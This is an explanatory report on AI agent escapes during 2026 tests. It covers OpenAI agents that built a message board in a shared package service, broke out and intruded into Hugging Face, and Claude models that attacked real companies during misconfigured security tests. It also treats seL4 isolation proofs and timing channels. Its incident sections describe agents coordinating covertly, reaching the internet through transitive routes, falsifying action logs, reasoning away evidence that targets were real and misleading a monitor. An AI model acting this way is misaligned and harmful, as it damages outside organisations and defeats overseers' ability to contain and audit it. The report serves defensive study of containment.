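The notes began during training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. It tried to get them through Artifactory and failed, but accidentally left a file there. On 12 May an agent in another run was missing a file. It reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

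The agents could do this without exploiting a software flaw because OpenAI had given many runs the same credential for installing packages, and that credential also let them save files. In Lampson's terms, Artifactory was a storage channel.

OpenAI's timeline refers to "shared reader credentials", while JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) refers to an upload credential that agents used as shared memory. If these are the same credential, "reader" was another label that understated the agents' access. Neither company explains why an agent that only installs packages needed permission to save anything.

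Even without that permission, a cache can act as a storage channel, because it keeps copies of what its users download. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents discovered one another partly in this way, when agents looking for a way to cheat noticed traces of other agents' downloads in Artifactory.

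OpenAI's first repair closed one way for agents to write to the shared service but missed another. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs and rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the notes. By the evening of 8 July, an agent had started a new message board, because the rebuilt service still let agents create entries without logging in.

Stored messages also outlast the run that wrote them. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access to the service. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this unless someone also deleted what they had stored.

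Keeping runs separate matters even when nothing leaves the sandbox. Suppose the company with the sales agent runs five copies of it and accepts the weekly total only if all five agree. If the copies share a folder, one could save its total and the others could repeat it, so their agreement would not be an independent check. OpenAI had a similar reason to separate its runs, since a test score should reflect what one agent can do without help. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents on the message board reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

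### Direct and transitive access

OpenAI's block on direct connections worked at least once. On 9 July, an agent that had broken out of its container tried to reach the internet, and the outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory.

Artifactory had an internet connection to download packages, so the agents could indirectly reach anything they could make it contact. OpenAI meant it to contact only package registries, but agents used previously unknown flaws in it to reach other destinations. "No direct Internet access" still described the containers accurately, but an operator who read it as "no internet access" would have been wrong, much like AWS customers whose isolated code could still use a name resolver.

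OpenAI seems to have relied on Artifactory to limit where its own requests went, since agents could use it to reach unrelated websites. A separate firewall that let Artifactory contact only the registries would have made the flaws much less useful. The firewall would still have left a possible route out, because strangers can publish packages on public registries.

Agents could also use WebCache to change things on the web, although most people would expect a web cache only to supply copies of pages. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run, which were allowed to use WebCache, found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They used these tokens in requests sent through WebCache to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

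An operator has to follow each permitted connection one step further to find transitive access. If the sales agent can reach an internal service that converts documents, the company should check what that service can reach and whether the agent can influence where the service connects. An update to the service may change the answers, even if the agent's settings stay the same.

### From the first note to disclosure

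| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note, asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop |
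| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes Artifactory unavailable |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI discovers the compromise, rebuilds Artifactory and resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and link its agents to the break-in |
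| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The alert of 27 June was OpenAI's best chance to prevent the break-in. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and understood that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the run continued. OpenAI has not published the reasoning behind this. Probing a network looks normal in a test of hacking skills, so the responders may have thought an agent was just pursuing its task too aggressively.

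A week later the volume of the agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline, which led to a full investigation. The outage got more attention than the earlier signs that agents were communicating and reaching the internet, perhaps because a broken package service stops other people's work. Colleagues had seen the message board in May and June, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about it or understand its significance. They treated the problem as a compromised server, repaired it, and let the tests resume on 7 July.

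When Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials.

By then, the agents had run code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

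### Unsolved tasks

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of them (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part in the discussions.

According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, though some of the 198 tasks may just be very hard. The agents in the earlier training runs had also been stuck, in their case because they lacked a file. The coding agents in *Knowing When to Stop* behaved similarly when stuck.

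OpenAI first said the agents were looking for the test's solutions at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues later found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating, but had read ExploitGym's published paper and believed the scorer would reject an answer they had not found in the intended way. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how answers were found. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had broken into another company "for no improvement on evaluation score".

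These agents acted on a false belief about their own test, so an operator can't estimate the risk of an escape by asking what an agent would gain from it. OpenAI now trains its models to recognise a broken task and then stop or ask for help. This should make escapes less common, but the environment still has to contain an agent that does neither.

### The independent review

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, along with the contents of the message board.

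Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share used the board. Once the attack was under way, a few agents refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 then active on the board joined in, often after recognising that it was outside their task and unethical.

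OpenAI did not pay for the review and allowed the researchers to publish their conclusions, but it could remove confidential information. The researchers wrote that they knew of no important removals beyond those marked in the text. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether the planned repairs were adequate. The review is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did but provides little evidence about whether the new environment is better.

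There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's publicly available model, to analyse it. About 5% of the agents involved had run on that same model, and the rest on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues warn that the analysis contained errors and that they could not rule out deception by GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was not available for them to question or test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

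The two accounts differ about the reliability of the records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the recorded result of at least one action in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs. An operator who uses logs to confirm that an agent stayed inside its environment should make sure the agent can't alter them.

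### Whether the environment was isolated at all

Some critics reject OpenAI's description. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, said that permission to connect to a package service meant the environment was not truly sealed off (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). She compared it with nuclear plants, which often physically separate a system from the internet (an "air gap").

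In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the design "a classic security isolation/segregation failure". OpenAI put the agents in separate containers but connected them all to a writable service with internet access. Many agents also used the same credential, so Artifactory could not distinguish between runs. Horatau argues that much of what OpenAI presents as evidence of the models' abilities resulted from both the models and a poorly designed environment.

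This criticism is convincing for the message board. A single agent started it with an ordinary note, and a reviewer could have predicted it by asking who could write to Artifactory and who could read from it. The criticism is less convincing for the escape, which required several previously unknown flaws. JFrog puts the computing time for the full chain of events at three million GPU hours (a GPU is a chip that runs AI models). The same environment might have contained less capable or less persistent agents for years. But OpenAI built the test to find out how well its models could discover such flaws, so it had more reason than most operators to expect them to succeed.

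JFrog concludes instead that the speed of repair is now "the leading security factor". Fast repairs do help its other customers, who run the same software. But they were not enough to contain these agents, which used a different weakness to get back on the internet within two days of the July rebuild. JFrog also has an interest in presenting the incident as a success for quick patching, since the flaws were in its product.

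Security practitioners interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) recommended a true air gap for the most capable models. Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture said that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore". A properly maintained air gap would almost certainly have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to load every package in advance, which is inconvenient but possible for a fixed set of tasks.

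An air gap would not have stopped the notes, though, because agents that share a package service can leave messages in it even when it has no internet connection. To isolate runs from each other, OpenAI would have to give each run its own copy of the packages, or use a service that stores nothing one run can influence and another can see.

### OpenAI's new isolation rules

OpenAI first blocked the agents' access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from the environment. OpenAI also began requiring each run to use a small virtual machine, which isolates a program from the host computer more strongly than a container does.

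The most important new rule bars high-risk or untrusted work from "direct or transitive Internet access". The words "or transitive" close the loophole in the July description by covering services such as Artifactory. OpenAI says it enforces the rule with technical controls and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

The rule has an exception for a service that provides cached internet content. If the service holds only pages that OpenAI saved earlier, an agent's request never reaches the outside. But in August OpenAI still allowed live fetching through the same service for some other research, case by case. The protection for high-risk work would then partly depend on the service treating different users differently, the kind of distinction that agents had broken in Artifactory. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier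 model training* that OpenAI went further in October and moved the training of its top models to a cached web.

High-risk work also has two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding group of machines. OpenAI wants the layers to be independent, so that an agent that defeats one still faces the other. If each layer failed once in a hundred attempts for unrelated reasons, both would fail together about once in ten thousand. But this arithmetic assumes that the agent has to defeat the layers. If both layers allow traffic to the same package service, an agent can reach it without either one failing. The rule on transitive access is therefore still needed alongside the second layer.

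OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to attack the environment regularly and check whether its security invariants still hold. An invariant is a property that must stay true while the system around it changes, such as "no high-risk run can reach the internet by any route". OpenAI points out that gaps often appear when several harmless-looking changes combine over days or weeks. Regular testing suits this problem better than a single review at launch. Artifactory's rebuild in July, for example, removed the known weaknesses, but agents found others in the rebuilt version.

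OpenAI has also changed its rules so that staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts from the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the responders knew that the activity was real and still let the run continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so their performance on it does not show how well they would detect a different one.

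In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation.

On 23 October, OpenAI published early results from its attacks on the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists new paths to the internet, communication between isolated tasks, and escapes from the strengthened virtual machines among the attacking agents' findings. Both gaps from July had reappeared in some form, even though OpenAI had redesigned the environment to close them. This is a strong reason to repeat the tests after every significant change and to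 attach a date to any claim that an environment is isolated.

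## Told there was no internet: Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access during security tests, but nothing on the network enforced this. The models reached the internet and, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to break through a barrier to do so.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built the environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. Because of a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, the environment did have internet access,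 and neither company noticed until July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes a correction explaining that the models did not "escape".

### What the review found

Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, it found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Four of the six had attacked the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents, each involving a different model and a different organisation:

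- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company, took login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 outside systems installed it in less than an hour. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages. The scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to get into the company's database.
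- An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions. The earliest incident then known dated from April, so the error had gone unnoticed for about three months. US congressman Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

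In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth, earlier incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another party's systems. Anthropic explained in September that its first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of a connection, such as public internet addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search was better than the first because it didn't depend on anyone knowing in advance which runs had been connected. It found no other cases as serious.

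### The agent as a reader of the label

In Anthropic's tests, the agent was told it had no internet access, and this affected what it did. A database, by contrast, behaves the same whether or not its operator thinks an account is read-only. If that were true and the agent had no internet access, any website it reached would have to be part of the simulation. Realistic company websites are common in these exercises, so a real one would not look out of place.

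Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took to be staged. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it treated them as a scripted part of the exercise.

The models responded differently to signs that the systems were real:

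| Model | How it described the real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Tried to abort the task eight times, but kept attacking until its budget ran out |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated, after briefly suspecting otherwise | Continued until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Stopped |

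In July, Anthropic pointed out that only the newest model, which was internal, had stopped on its own, but warned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. The warning was justified, because when researchers later replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic used similar replays to test how much the models' stated beliefs mattered. The researchers edited what a model had seen, restarted it from that point and checked whether it still took the harmful action. In Mythos 5's case, they added signs that the network was real, just before the point where it had committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It abandoned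 its original route only when a line in the output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

Opus 4.7 responded more to statements about permission. It acted against the real website in about 69% of unedited replays. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a message from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

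These results suggest that the false label explains only part of what happened. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggest this. AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools, and its prompt identified the networks they were allowed to attack. It still found 19 unsanctioned events, two of them involving an OpenAI model (OpenAI, 2026). *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 invented identities to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. AISI thinks the events may have happened partly because it never told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

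A false label can also mislead the software that supervises an agent. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after a run, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning but kept the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. So a monitor needs information about the network from a source other than the agent it is checking.

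### An operational failure or an alignment failure

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. In an alignment failure, the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline and instructed them to capture the flag, so it considered their mistake arguably reasonable.

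Casar found this unconvincing, particularly for Mythos 5, which had correctly identified the danger but then found reasons to dismiss it. He also objected that nobody outside Anthropic could test its assurances while it withheld the logs.

A week after Casar's letter, Anthropic withdrew much of its July interpretation of the incidents. It now attributes them partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also released the transcript of this run.

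The September assessment traces part of the problem to a training decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was blocked. Employees found the version without these exercises more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model's behaviour worse.

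The September reading is more convincing, but the operational failure is no less important. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models reached real companies through the open connection, and their reasoning helps explain why most of them carried on.

An operator should fix the connection first, because a working block is effective regardless of what the model concludes. Newer models are still not reliable enough to replace a block. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test, because the simulation software tried to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models also took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment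 was simulated.

### Checks that would have helped

Anthropic said the two companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by validating every internet path before the tests, monitoring the logs live, and reviewing transcripts and network records more thoroughly. Anthropic also thought a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

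The word "every" matters in the first check because a route to the internet can be indirect. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model's environment had direct internet access, so a simple connection test would have revealed it. The internal research model reached the internet through the machines it had been told to attack, and a test of direct access from its own machine could have missed that route.

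In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added monitors that step in if the model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet. They block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic later found that these monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents.

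Anthropic also asked outside organisations to follow new rules when they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment should connect only to the service that runs the model, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model try to break out of the environment beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

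Another rule is to confirm that the task can be solved. In three of the four incidents, the model had trouble with its assigned target before it looked elsewhere. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable, and the command for aborting the task failed because of another configuration error. When researchers gave the research model a working way to end the task, it did so in every replay, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Similarly, *Knowing When to Stop* found that coding agents made far fewer unsafe requests once they could report that they were blocked.

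Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". This is a good change because a model that finds an open connection on a misconfigured network can still tell that it should not use it.

The same advice applies to ordinary work. Suppose the company with the sales agent tells the agent that its customer database is a test copy when it is the real one. The agent may treat deleting records as harmless. An instruction not to delete any records would be safer, and an account without permission to delete them would be safer still.

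Instructions can also lose their effect over a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted scope immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a limit stated once at the start would have been a weak safeguard.

Some critics object to any testing of models without their usual safeguards. Tom Kellermann of the security company TrendAI said that removing them meant "inviting systemic risk", according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic, like OpenAI, removed them to measure what the models can do. Its own condition, that such tests are safe only if the environment keeps the model contained, is more useful than an objection to all such tests.

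### Responsibility shared between developer and evaluator

Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the evaluator's account from August, focuses on the website that shared a name with a fictional company. Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real business, but it missed this one. It says the incidents were hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of turns into a run. Monitoring tools also flag the simulated attacks models are supposed to carry out, so a real one is easy to overlook.

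Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised this account in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular blamed human oversight, noted that the real website was little known, and warned that new websites can appear after a test is designed. Woodward pointed out that these explanations imply three different causes, and that rechecking names would address only the last. He also objected that Irregular gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and set no criteria for checking them, so that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The Record adds that Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total.

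Irregular's focus on the name is also too narrow. Anthropic's other three incidents did not start with a shared name, and the shared name would have caused no harm on a sealed network. In their statements, neither company explains what it thought the other was responsible for. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with its customers. That process should specify who checks the connection before each run. Otherwise, each company can assume the other has done it.

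The same evaluator's mistake affected other developers. OpenAI disclosed on 4 August that Irregular had also told OpenAI's models they had no internet access while a misconfiguration left them connected. One test used a fictional name that matched a real website, and the model broke into the site. The next day, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had disclosed (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Three developers therefore had the same false assurance from Irregular, and using an outside evaluator gave none of them an independent check on it.

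Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

### The European Commission's response

The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. In October 2026, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

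Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their yearly sales since 2 August.

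The main legal dispute is over the Act's exemption for research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In October, legal experts questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happened during testing.

There is a reasonable case for protecting such tests, because developers run them to discover a model's dangers before the public can use it. But the companies whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part in the research. The exemption may also be harder to apply to some models than to others, because Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 became commercial products, while most of the agents in OpenAI's incident ran on an unreleased model.

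## Isolation proved correct, with timing left out: the seL4 kernel

OpenAI and Anthropic relied on isolated test environments without publishing an exact statement of what the isolation ruled out. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, have published one. seL4 can divide a computer into partitions, each with its own programs and data. A company could run its sales agent in one partition and the program that sends its email in another.

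The developers wrote mathematical proofs that seL4 keeps partitions apart, and had a computer check every step. They had to define "apart" and list their assumptions, so anyone can look up what the guarantee leaves out, most importantly timing.

### Noninterference

The property behind the proof comes from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One party does not interfere with another if removing everything the first party did would leave the second party's observations unchanged.

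Call the party with the secrets High and the other party Low. Let w be any sequence of actions by the two of them, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without High's actions. Let view(w) be everything Low observes when the system carries out w. High does not interfere with Low if, for every w,

view(w) = view(purge(w))

Suppose High is the sales agent and Low is another program on the same computer. The agent saves a 1 GB file, and Low then sees 49 GB of free disk space. If the agent hadn't saved the file, Low would have seen 50 GB. The agent therefore interferes with Low, even though Low can't open the file and neither program broke an access rule.

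Noninterference applies in one direction, so Low could still send sales figures to the agent. But it is too strict for most real systems, because an agent that delivers a report has to affect whoever reads it. seL4's version lets the operator list permitted flows. For example, the operator might allow data to flow from the agent to a checking program, and from the checking program to the email program, but not directly from the agent to the email program. The kernel then ensures that the agent's data can reach the email program only through the checker. The kernel's proof does not cover whether the checker stops the right messages.

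### What the 2013 proof covers

Earlier proofs of this kind applied to simplified models of a kernel. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved the property for the 8,830 lines of C code that implement the seL4 kernel. The proof assumes that every program running after startup is malicious, knows how the whole system is set up, and works with the others to break the policy. The guarantee covers storage channels through memory, the processor's registers and the kernel's records.

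Murray and colleagues did not use the purge formula. seL4 gives partitions turns on a fixed schedule, so each partition can work out how many turns the others have had, and there is no point in trying to hide this. They instead compared two possible states of the system, s and t. The two states must agree on the schedule, on the contents of a partition p, and on everything the policy allows to affect p. They can differ in any other way, including in the secrets that other partitions hold. If both run for the same number of steps and end in states s′ and t′, then

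contents of p in s′ = contents of p in t′

Since p ends up the same in both cases, it can't have learned anything about the differences.

The work took about 51 person-months, on top of roughly 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the kernel works correctly. It exposed several channels, some of which surprised people who had worked with seL4 for years. For instance, the kernel deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so a partition that gave up its own permission could find out whether another partition still had one. The researchers closed this channel by requiring that a spare copy of every permission that crosses between partitions be stored where no partition can delete it.

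A proof doesn't need a complete list of channels, which Lampson thought nobody could make, because the researchers can't finish the proof while any step lets a secret affect p. But this works only for the parts of the machine in the mathematical model. Murray and colleagues give the example of moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgetting to clear them between turns. The registers could leak data even though the proof might still hold.

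The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The initial setup matches the intended policy | A partition could start with access it should not have |
| The hardware, compiler, startup code and 450 lines of low-level code work correctly | The running kernel could differ from the one in the proof |
| Devices cannot write directly to memory | A device could move data between partitions without the kernel |
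| The kernel's timer is the only device that can interrupt a program | A partition could learn about another's devices |
| Nobody removes a communication path between partitions | The removal could send a signal in the forbidden direction |

Later work extended the proofs of correct function to the compiled program, which reduces reliance on the compiler. An operator still has to check the other assumptions for each machine. Murray and colleagues write that, apart from a few changes to the code, the proof "makes seL4 no more secure than it was to begin with", though it provides strong evidence of how secure the kernel already was.

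Even "formally verified" can suggest more than the developers have proved. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026), Sison explained that the kernel's code provably follows a formal specification, but nobody had proved that the specification does everything the English reference manual describes. Proofs for some of the missing cases were almost complete. Until they are finished, a developer who relies on the manual is relying partly on descriptions that have not been proved.

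### Timing and "time protection"

The seL4 verification "has no concept of time", according to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), so it can't establish whether one partition can affect another's speed. In practice, one can, because processors keep recently used data in caches, small memories that are faster than main memory. When two partitions take turns on a processor, one partition's data can push the other's out of the cache, which slows the other slightly. If the length of the delay depends on a secret, the delay carries information about the secret.

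Researchers call a timing leak a covert channel when a program sends the signal deliberately, and a side channel when a program leaks information unintentionally through its normal work. A timing leak therefore doesn't require a malicious agent.

In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) measured how much information such channels carry. On an Intel processor, they kept the partitions' own data separate in the cache but let the partitions share one copy of the kernel. One program could still send 0.79 bits to another every two milliseconds on average, or 395 bits per second.

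They then added protections to an experimental version of seL4:

- Each partition gets its own area of the larger caches and its own copy of the kernel.
- The kernel clears the smaller caches between turns, because it can't divide them.
- The kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next turn, because clearing takes longer when there is more to clear.
- Devices can interrupt a partition only if they belong to it.

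With these protections, the measured leak fell to 0.0006 bits per round. Most test programs ran less than 2% slower with only half of the cache. The leak through another channel on the Intel processor fell from 2.7 bits per round to about 0.05 but did not stop. Ge and colleagues attributed the remaining leak to a feature that loads data before a program requests it, which the kernel could not reset.

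The design by Ge and colleagues does not stop programs on different processor cores from signalling through the memory connection they share. In a public cloud, where many operators run agents, they tried to stop only side channels. They considered covert channels impossible to prevent there because customers' programs can communicate with the outside world anyway.

Ge and colleagues concluded that operating systems should provide time protection and can do so with little overhead, but that processor makers would have to help close the remaining gaps. Researchers have since added the missing features to RISC-V, an open processor design. *fence.t.s* (2024) reports that a new instruction for clearing a processor's internal state closed every timing channel tested within a single core. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), Buckley, Sison and colleagues specified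 what the hardware must do and proved that a system meeting those requirements would have time protection. They then had to connect this result to more than a million lines of existing seL4 proofs.

The proof of time protection for the kernel's abstract model was still in progress in September, according to Sison's talk *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026). According to the abstract published by the seL4 Summit (2026), a new approach has removed the main reason earlier attempts kept breaking the existing proofs. The current proof covers only total isolation, in which partitions never communicate.

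When partitions do communicate, one with read-only access to shared memory can still send information to one that can write to that memory. Sison points out that "mere reads" change what is in the cache, so the writer can detect that the reader has looked, even though the reader has changed no data. Copying the data between separate areas of memory prevents this, but it slowed transfers by about 19–34% in tests on seL4. Sison's group is now working on a faster solution that uses the new hardware.

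### How much a slow channel can carry

If nobody can close a channel completely, an operator can try to limit its speed. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, classed rates above 100 bits per second as high and rates below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that systems be able to record the use of channels faster than one bit every ten seconds.

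How reassuring these thresholds are depends on the size of the secret. A 256-bit encryption key is short, while a customer list might fill a megabyte, or eight million bits:

| Rate | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a 1 MB customer list |
|---|---|---|
| 395 bits per second (shared kernel, as measured by Ge and colleagues) | 0.6 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 22 hours |
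| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 93 days |
| 0.1 bits per second | 43 minutes | 2.5 years |

A limit of one bit per second would protect the customer list well but would barely protect the key. At that rate, a program could leak 112 such keys in one eight-hour session, the longest that AWS's code interpreter allows.

Ge and colleagues regard a channel that leaks less than a thousandth of a bit per round as closed or negligible. But at one round every two milliseconds, the 0.0006 bits they measured would amount to 0.3 bits per second, enough to leak a key in about 14 minutes. A real attacker would probably need longer, because the measurement assumes a receiver with unlimited computing power. Whether the leak is negligible also depends on what the partition contains.

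An operator usually can't measure these rates, but can decide which secrets an agent's environment holds. The company with the sales agent could keep its encryption keys on a different machine and change the agent's passwords after each run. A slow leak might then not reveal a password until after it had been replaced.

### Why watching an agent is not enough

Many operators rely on monitors to catch what their isolation misses. Anthropic, for example, now uses monitors that block an escape attempt before it runs. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a single run and can stop the program before a bad step. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing later in the run can repair it. "Never delete a sales record" meets this condition, because the monitor can stop the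 run at the first attempted deletion.

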